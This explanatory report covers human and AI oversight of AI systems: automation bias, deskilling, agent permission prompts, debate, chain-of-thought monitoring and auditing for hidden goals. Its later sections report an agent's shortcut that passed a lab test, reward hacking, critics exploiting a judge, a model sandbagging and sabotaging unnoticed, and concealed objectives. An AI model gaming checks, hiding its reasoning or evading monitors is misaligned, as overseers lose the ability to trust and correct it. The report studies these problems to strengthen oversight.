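Even after an employer settles whose standard of fairness applies, its overseers may approve whatever the software suggests. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to stop looking for its errors, because a machine produced it. The employer might try to reduce this bias by adding explanations to the software's suggestions, teaching the overseers about AI, or appointing people with long experience of hiring. Researchers have tested versions of all three. The results are mostly disappointing, but they give some idea of what would work better.

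### Automation bias

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that monitored the gauges too. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded only 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. Psychologists call this an *omission error*, because the person misses something that the machine didn't report. A *commission error* is doing something wrong because the machine recommended it. Students with the aid did this about 65% of the time when it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted.

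Knowing the work well helps people avoid being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions, but doesn't fully protect them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did so 82% and 46% of the time. The groups were almost equally good when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have seen hardly any benefit from experience.

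*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, describes *anchoring*, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own. A hospital could counter this by having nurses record a triage level before the tool shows its recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested measures of this kind with 199 people, such as making them decide first or wait for the AI's answer. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they got the suggestion with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A hospital that chose software based on what staff liked might therefore get a design that does less to stop them accepting wrong suggestions.

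### Do explanations help people catch errors?

By 2020, several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in all of the studies they reviewed, the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is so much more accurate than the person, an explanation can raise the joint score just by persuading people to defer to the AI more often, so a higher score is little evidence that explanations help people catch the AI's errors.

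Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to how people had done in trials. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation with a percentage showing how confident it was, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation. Participants earned a bonus for high accuracy, but on the reviews they couldn't earn it by copying the AI.

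On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations, even those written by a person, also produced no significant gain on the other two tasks.

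This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In terms of signal detection theory, the explanations mostly changed people's response bias (how readily they accepted recommendations) and did little for their sensitivity (how well they could tell right ones from wrong ones). An overseer who reads persuasive reasons for every recommendation will reject fewer of them, good and bad alike. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on that task were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

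Explanations may have added so little partly because the confidence figure was already very informative. Of the eight reviews in each set that the AI got wrong, seven were in the half where it was less confident. Bansal and colleagues tried to use this by also showing the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Doubting a recommendation only helps someone who can work out the right answer, and people had no cue to doubt the one mistake in each set that the AI made confidently.

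A different approach is to show people the whole model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula itself, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

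People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had gained some behavioural understanding. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped.

The last apartment was a test of whether people would notice a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this less than those who couldn't. The test statistics in the paper correspond to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, and 0.3 in the second, which had 750. These effects are small, but they are the opposite of what most people would expect. Everything needed to spot the mistake was on the screen, since a third bathroom obviously adds little to a home for one or two people.

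Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A short warning that a case is unusual therefore seems more useful than showing people how the model works, at least for people without special training. The software can only give such a warning if someone has worked out what counts as unusual.

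Later research suggests that some kinds of explanation do help. Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023) had people think aloud as they used an AI's help on two prediction tasks. Some explanations showed which features of a case influenced the AI, and others showed similar past cases. The feature explanations made people rely on the AI too much and didn't improve their decisions. People made better decisions with the past cases than with the features, and with the past cases, people and AI together did better than either alone.

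The loan model shows why this might be. If its explanation is that a ten-month dip in earnings raised the applicant's score, the loan officer learns something about the model but has nothing to compare the dip with. If the explanation is instead a set of four past applicants with similar dips, the officer may see that three of them had lost their jobs, whereas this applicant was on parental leave. The officer can then use what they know about lending to reject the comparison.

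Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found something similar with chatbots. In a controlled experiment with 308 people answering factual questions, explanations made people rely more on the chatbot's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Lumbroso takes this to support his view that a record should give its reader something to check.

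But a source helps only if somebody opens it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people treated the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. A manager who wants sources to work as a check would have to give staff time to read them, and might record how often they do so.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Overseers could also learn about AI in general, to know what kinds of mistakes to expect. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants identified aircraft, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or from a human, and could then change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

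People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate how much they have. An organisation that gave its overseers a one-hour introduction to AI might move them from slight distrust to over-reliance. But the experiment varied the advice people received, not what they knew, so it can't show that teaching people about AI would have this effect. People who already know a little about AI may rely on it more because they like it.

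Knowing about AI may also make people overestimate how well they are doing with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. This is only a correlation, but it resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, since familiarity with the tool may have made people feel that they had mastered the task.

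In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some used an AI that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, though the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions.

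In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. So some of the failure was not due to a lack of understanding. Sterz and colleagues would say these overseers lacked fitting intentions as well as knowledge. A table of approval rates by nationality would probably have helped these professionals more than a course on machine learning, because discrimination is rarely visible in single cases.

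Teaching people about AI may still help. The studies measured general knowledge of AI, whereas the trainees in the chemical plant experiment benefited from rules that connected particular faults to what they saw on the panel. The equivalent for a triage tool would be a list of the kinds of patients it tends to misjudge, with examples to practise on. The general-knowledge studies didn't test this sort of training, which is probably the sort most worth testing.

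### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Experience with the work was the most promising protection in the mammogram study, but people may lose that experience by relying on AI. Mitchell and colleagues take this worry from psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, then leave people with the parts that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. People usually have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both of these already hard tasks harder.

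Research since the 1940s has shown that even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. People who monitor an automated process are also badly prepared to take over, because manual skills fade without practice and because people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. An operator who has watched a plant run itself for years may have become inexperienced, yet a takeover tends to come when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. An operator who has to step in suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the plant has been doing, and building one takes time.

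Bainbridge thought that the first automated plants benefited from operators who had learned to run plants by hand, and that later ones would not have this advantage. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. A hospital that buys an excellent triage tool may well cut its triage training instead.

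### Evidence that people lose skills

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in research published by Anthropic, tested whether people fail to learn a skill when an AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly in junior jobs, who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library that lets a program handle several tasks at once. All of them completed short coding tasks using Trio, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

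The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could have been chance. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill needed to check code written by an AI. Scores also seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or asked follow-up questions about the code it wrote, typically scored 65% or more, while those who handed the work over scored below 40%. People chose how to use it, so the better scores may partly reflect who was keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it measured what people learned in about an hour, not over a career.

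Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who were already experienced in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They worked at four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies done *without* the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5.

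If the doctors had become worse at searching on their own, this would be a striking case of what Bainbridge described, after only a few months. But clinics weren't randomly assigned to get the AI, and other things changed at the same time. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, far more than before, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it arrived. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors' own searching may have declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it. We can't separate these explanations using the study's data. The results don't yet prove that AI made the doctors less skilled, but they are a good reason to run a randomized trial and to keep measuring how well doctors do without AI.

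### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than either study and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They review research on automation, chatbots and agents, and conclude that using AI for long periods weakens people's attention, judgement and knowledge of the work, all of which oversight depends on. Oversight is especially hard for an agent's user, who is trying to get something done while also approving actions, following a plan with many steps and watching for harm. Many users get into the habit of approving every request, which Mitchell and colleagues call *approval fatigue*.

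Mitchell and colleagues also describe how this could make the AI itself worse. A tired overseer approves things quickly. If the developer treats approval as a sign of success and trains the next version on it, the model learns to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make careful checking even less likely, and the cycle continues. They present this as a possibility. Researchers have observed parts of it, such as people's preference for chatbots that agree with them, but the paper doesn't report anyone measuring the whole cycle.

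The slogan combines several problems with different timescales and remedies. Fatigue sets in within hours and goes away after a rest. Skill takes longer to lose, and restoring it requires practice. A junior programmer who never learned to find faults needs to be taught. Lin and colleagues' Cognitive Integrity Threshold is meant to detect the last two problems, but a person could pass its tests when rested and still approve anything when tired.

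Most of the evidence also concerns people who use AI to help with their own work, as the programmers and the colonoscopy doctors did, rather than people whose job is to check the AI. Someone who still does triage unaided three days a week and checks the tool's recommendations on the other two might lose little skill, or even learn from the tool's mistakes. Overseers seem most likely to lose skill when checking the tool replaces doing the work themselves.

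Several of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose follow from this. Staff would regularly do the task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and take compulsory breaks. Managers would plant known errors, as in the sensitivity tests described earlier, and send overseers who missed them for a rest or retraining. They could also watch for review times that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance.

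Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the agent is working. The second is that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reason is fairly convincing, but the second is weaker because some of what people learn about one version, such as checking whether an agent really ran its tests, should still be useful with the next.

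### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Data from real use could show whether people become better or worse supervisors with practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked permission for each action by default. Users could let it act without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval, and could interrupt it at any time. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

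| | New users | Experienced users | If they supervise skilfully | If they have become complacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% | They know which work needs no approval | They are tired of reading requests |
| Turns they interrupt | 5% | About 9% | They notice trouble sooner | They step in only after something has plainly gone wrong |

Anthropic favours the interpretation that users supervise skilfully. In this view, new users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest form of complacency, in which people stop paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't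 intervene much more often". Both descriptions are accurate, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but over 90% of turns still ran without interruption.

The figures don't show which of the two readings is right, because they count interruptions without showing which mistakes people missed. Someone who turns off permission requests loses the chance to refuse an action, so some interruptions may replace refusals. People also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had enough help to carry on alone. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start, since those who had bad experiences with the agent could have given up by then.

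The permission requests may not have given much protection in the first place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent and, partway through, saw a clearly dangerous command in place of a normal request. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result in August 2026 to support its decision to replace these requests, by default on several of its plans, with an automatic check it had built. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But even if real users are several times more careful, they would still miss many dangerous commands.

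So an experienced user who turns off the requests may be giving up very little protection. According to the same post, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission. This suggests that people think harder about one large decision than about each of many small ones, though the rates don't measure how well people catch errors, since rejecting a plan can be a matter of taste and most requests are presumably harmless.

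A better test would be to plant errors in the agent's work for new and experienced users and count how many each group caught. Experienced users would be showing skill if they interrupted the agent mostly when it was doing harm, but complacency if they interrupted slow, correct work and let fast, wrong work through.

### Checking an agent's work in a biology laboratory

The testers in Anthropic's experiment had to judge one command at a time, but agents also make mistakes that can't be seen in any single command. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do ordinary research tasks. Passi also co-wrote the position paper with Mitchell, so the two works are not fully independent.

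In one task, the agent had data on how fast a group of fruit flies moved while a small light went on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed, then average those figures across the group. It produced a tidy file with numbers close enough to the right ones to pass the laboratory's test. When the researchers reviewed its work, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

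The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer with another group of flies. Nobody could have seen this from the result. An expert in neural networks might also have missed it in the record without knowing that biologists average each fly's data separately first, because flies differ. To find the mistake, the researchers needed both to understand the task and to have a record of the agent's steps.

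Records of what AI agents do are often too long to read. In an example from Passi and Singh, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. An agent's summary of its own reasoning is shorter but less reliable, since it may leave out what really happened.

The laboratory's lead researcher used a quicker check. For a task about how flies walk, he plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't do this, he can see at a glance that something has already gone wrong. The plot works because it shows him something about flies, which he understands, rather than about the agent.

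It can't reveal every mistake. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering can shift every label by one video frame, so that it marks a leg as lifted at slightly the wrong moment. The program runs without errors and the plot still looks right. To catch this, somebody has to know that the mistake is common and check for it.

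The researchers also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Detailed instructions left the agent less room to invent a shortcut, and in one small experiment it did slightly better with them, though it cost more to run. But someone had to know the method and write it down beforehand. If the instructions supplied too much of the solution, success was also weaker evidence of what the agent could do for a scientist who gave it only the goal.

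This was one laboratory, and its members were looking for mistakes as part of their research, so they probably checked more thoroughly than most users would have time to. They had also learned to do the analysis themselves, so they could compare the agent's steps with the ones they would have taken. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that future researchers could lose this advantage.

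## Overseeing a system that knows more than its overseer

The biologists caught the agent's shortcut with the fruit flies only because they had a record of its steps. If that record had been missing or misleading, their expertise would have helped them much less.

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, set out the general difficulty in 2016. Many AI systems learn from scores. A judge rates what the system does, and training makes highly rated actions more likely. But if the system has information about an action that the judge lacks, a bad action can get a high score, and training will then produce more of them. Christiano calls this the *informed oversight problem*. It can arise even when the judge is the more intelligent of the two, as Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out. The system has an advantage because it carried out the computation that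 led to the action, and the judge may see only the result. (To say that a system "knows" something here means only that its behaviour makes use of the information.)

### A copied picture

In Christiano's example, someone asks a system to draw an original picture, and the system submits a slightly altered copy of an existing one. The system needs only one picture to do this, but a judge who wants to be sure that the result is original has to compare it with every picture the system could have copied. Even a judge who is a far better artist than the system may be unable to tell that the picture was copied.

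Some invented numbers show how this affects training. Suppose the system could have copied any of a million pictures. The judge gives 0.8 out of 1 to the system's own best work, 0.95 to a disguised copy of a masterpiece, and 0 to a copy that the judge recognises. If the judge has time to compare each drawing with a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of the million, a copy earns $0.95(1-q)$ on average. Copying stops paying only when

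$$0.95(1-q) < 0.8, \quad\text{so}\quad q > 0.158$$

The judge would have to look through about 158,000 pictures for each drawing. A judge with time for only 1,000 would give copies an average score of 0.949, and training would steadily teach the system to plagiarize.

A harsher penalty could make up for the judge's lack of time. With 1,000 comparisons per drawing, a score of about −150 for a proven copy would make copying score worse on average than not copying. But the system would receive that penalty only once in a thousand copies, so it might be slow to learn not to copy, and a single false accusation would harm its training as much as a correct one would help.

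It would be better to tell the judge where the picture came from. If the system looked up a painting while it worked, the developer can show the judge which one. If it memorised the painting during training, the information is somewhere in its weights and there is no lookup to show. Christiano also considered training the system to explain itself, for instance by pointing out the existing picture most similar to its own. But an honest explanation would sometimes lower the drawing's score, so the two training goals conflict.

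### Knowing what the system knows, or checking what it claims

For Christiano, the overseer must know everything the system knows that bears on whether its conduct is good. This does not require full mechanistic understanding, since the overseer needs to know which painting the system drew on, but not how its weights stored that painting. Seeing everything the system sees is not enough, though, because an overseer could watch every bit that an agent sends across a hospital's network and not realise that one harmless-looking message lets an intruder in.

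A weaker requirement is that the overseer can check the claims they are given. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) looks for conditions under which a person could verify a model's answer this way, without seeing how the model works. An overseer can quickly check the claim that a drawing copies a particular painting by comparing the two, but this method makes it no easier to check that the drawing copies nothing. And if a system submits a copied picture without comment, an overseer who only checks claims has nothing to check.

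An overseer could reject anything they don't understand, but Christiano said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this would mean permanently giving up many of the things an AI could do for people. In his example, an AI proposes an unusual design for a particle accelerator and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People can either refuse the design or approve it and see what happens. A policy of rejecting whatever the overseer doesn't understand is also hard to state precisely, because nobody understands all the consequences of any action.

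Still, people who govern a system can refuse in a way that people who want the best possible accelerator can't. A hospital can limit an agent to work whose results staff can check, and a regulator can put the burden of proof on the developer. So in most cases governing seems to require only the weaker ability, provided that someone other than the system knows enough to raise the claims it leaves out. The strict requirement is more reasonable where approval itself trains the system, because the system will learn to exploit whatever the judge overlooks. It is also reasonable where an action could do serious harm before anyone sees the result. Nobody can yet meet it for a large model, so insisting on it in these cases would forbid those uses for now, which may be the right decision for some of them.

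### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a second AI could raise the missing claims. In a *debate*, two models argue before a judge who knows less than either, and each is rewarded for winning. If one model copies a painting, its opponent can search a million pictures for the original and show it to the judge, who only has to compare the two.

Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an answer, which resembles how most people use a chatbot. In studies from 2023 and 2024, when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, human judges often went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

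*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes uneven earlier evidence on whether debate helps judges. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that it helped when debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges all the information on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and found much smaller gains or none. Some of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters giving judges evidence, rather than from judges getting better at weighing arguments. Debate of this kind would still be useful against a plagiarist, because the original painting is the evidence the judge lacks.

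Elasky and colleagues then tested when debate helps a judge who can already see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings, the judge reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy, and its rate of accepting bad solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. Debate made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits what happens to people who treat a machine's output as testimony. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

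### Training on a judge's verdicts

Christiano's worry was about training, but few of these experiments trained a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model on hard mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker model, which solved about two thirds of the problems by itself. They knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

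Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is known as *reward hacking*. The researchers then had the same model play two roles, writing solutions and criticising them. The judge stayed close to its initial accuracy for much longer, and the model kept its gains.

At its best, the model got 74.7% of new problems right with debate and 72.6% without. It reached 77.3% when trained on the true answers, so debate recovered a bit under half of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, in a field without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

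The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long critiques. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which left some critics unable to explain a real error properly. They suspect that players trained this way will normally learn to fool the judge unless someone restricts them. To notice and fix the problem, they had to understand the judge's weakness, and they had the correct answers to help them.

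### Do debates help people?

The newest evidence on human judges is encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, who was equally likely to defend the true or the false statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

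The debate percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 at first and 53 later. Random guessing would be right half the time on average, and would get 53 or more right about one time in eleven. So the experiment is better evidence that debate can shift mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges. Groups whose votes the researchers weighted did best, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

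AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer who replaces human judges with cheaper models can't assume that what helps people will also help the models.

Debate also depends on the honest side being able to win. A dishonest debater might build an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the false step, or can't convince the judge that it is false. Theorists have proposed debate formats that should reduce this danger, but a mathematics problem with a single right answer is an easy test of them.

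### Reading a model's written reasoning

An overseer could also try to find out directly what the system knows. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as the *chain of thought*, before they answer. The overseer, or more often another model, checks this text for signs of trouble. For example, a system that copied a painting might have written there that nobody was likely to recognise the original.

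Monitoring a model's chain of thought is the easiest of the available methods because the evidence is in ordinary language. In July 2025, researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, called it valuable but "fragile" in a joint paper, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is fragile partly because the reasoning may not include what drove the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out the real cause. Training can make the problem worse. If a developer penalises suspicious-looking reasoning, the model may learn to write more innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour.

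When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. On one measure of that control, Astra scored 60.9% and Sol scored 16.1%. An overseer would prefer a model that can't choose what its reasoning reveals, although Forkast calls this change an improvement.

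In tests where OpenAI mostly told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in innocent text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks.

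That last figure is hard to interpret alongside the others. If the flags came from monitors that relied on written reasoning, some of the fall could be due to the monitors detecting less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Part of the concern is about Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses *looped Transformers*, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the reasoning can happen before the model writes anything. Several safety experts were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the precedent. If competitors take the design further, future models might do nearly all of their reasoning where nobody can read it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. One commentary, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, predicts that reading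 a model's reasoning will stop working as a way to monitor it within a year. The trend is bad, but that forecast seems too confident because much depends on choices that developers haven't made yet.

### Searching for a hidden objective

*Interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings, offers evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. In principle, it could meet Christiano's strict requirement by showing the judge that the model's representation of a particular painting was active as it drew.

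In a test published in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged teams of researchers to discover it. But expert auditors are too scarce for such a test to give statistically meaningful results, and no team could try again once it knew the answer.

Anthropic therefore gave the same challenge to AI auditors, which can start over as often as necessary. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single auditor found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on its first idea. When many auditors worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data were key to success. In one run, the auditor saw internal patterns suggesting that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the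 model. Anthropic had used this challenge while developing the auditor, so the success rates may be inflated.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, with 56 models that each conceal one of 14 habits, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. They gave an AI auditor different tools and let it make ten guesses about each model. Using ordinary conversation alone, the auditor had the right answer among its guesses 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% without examining the model's internals. With that tool, a helper model wrote various text openings, and the model under investigation continued them outside its usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal its habit.

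Interpretability tools helped with some models. The success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their habit from documents describing it and then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. One tool, which adjusted a model's internal state to make it more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence and the auditor failed to use it, just as the people who could see the apartment-pricing formula failed to use what they saw.

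Ten guesses counted as a success here if one was right, but in a real audit of a new model, the auditor would still have to work out which guess to believe.

### Putting internal states into words

A newer tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, is meant to make a model's internals readable. One component describes an internal state of the model in ordinary language, and a second component tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the description must have contained enough information to reproduce it.

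A good reconstruction doesn't show that every claim in the description is true. Suppose the description reads "the user is a nurse in Leeds who is asking about a dose". An auditor can change "Leeds" to "York" and run the second component again. If the rebuilt state hardly changes, the good reconstruction was not evidence that the user is in Leeds. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applied a similar check to the most noticeable specific claims in such descriptions and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of them. The other claims may be true, but the reconstruction gives an overseer no reason to believe them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a philosophical version of this objection and compares these tools with the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine whose owner opened its doors to show convincing clockwork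 while a human player hid inside.

The descriptions could still be good leads, as with the bottled water, if someone confirms them by other means. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, judge the tools by whether they help with auditing tasks, such as noticing that a hint misled a model or that it silently made something up. Their modified versions did better on these tasks and produced fewer false claims. They also found that training the tools for too long can make them worse at some of the tasks, so a developer who tracked only reconstruction quality could end up with a worse auditing tool.

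### Who checks the checker?

Nearly all these methods use one AI to check another, because people can't read everything models produce. One objection is that this only shifts the question of trust to the second AI. If a hospital can't tell whether its agent is reliable, why should it trust the model monitoring it? Adding a third model to watch the second doesn't seem to help, since somebody would have to vouch for the third.

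The best reply is that people can test a checker on errors they planted themselves. Because they know what the checker should find, they meet Christiano's strict requirement in those cases without being cleverer than either model. The chain of checkers can then end with a person who knows the answers. Anthropic tested two further AI auditors this way. One wrote tests for particular kinds of bad behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test correctly separated models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The other searched for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though it also produced many transcripts that a person had to review. With only ten behaviours to find, its long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

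Two checkers may also miss the same errors. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 9% get past both. If they learned from similar data and miss exactly the same errors, 30% get past both. A hospital can find out which case is closer to its own by giving both checkers the same planted errors and counting how many both miss.

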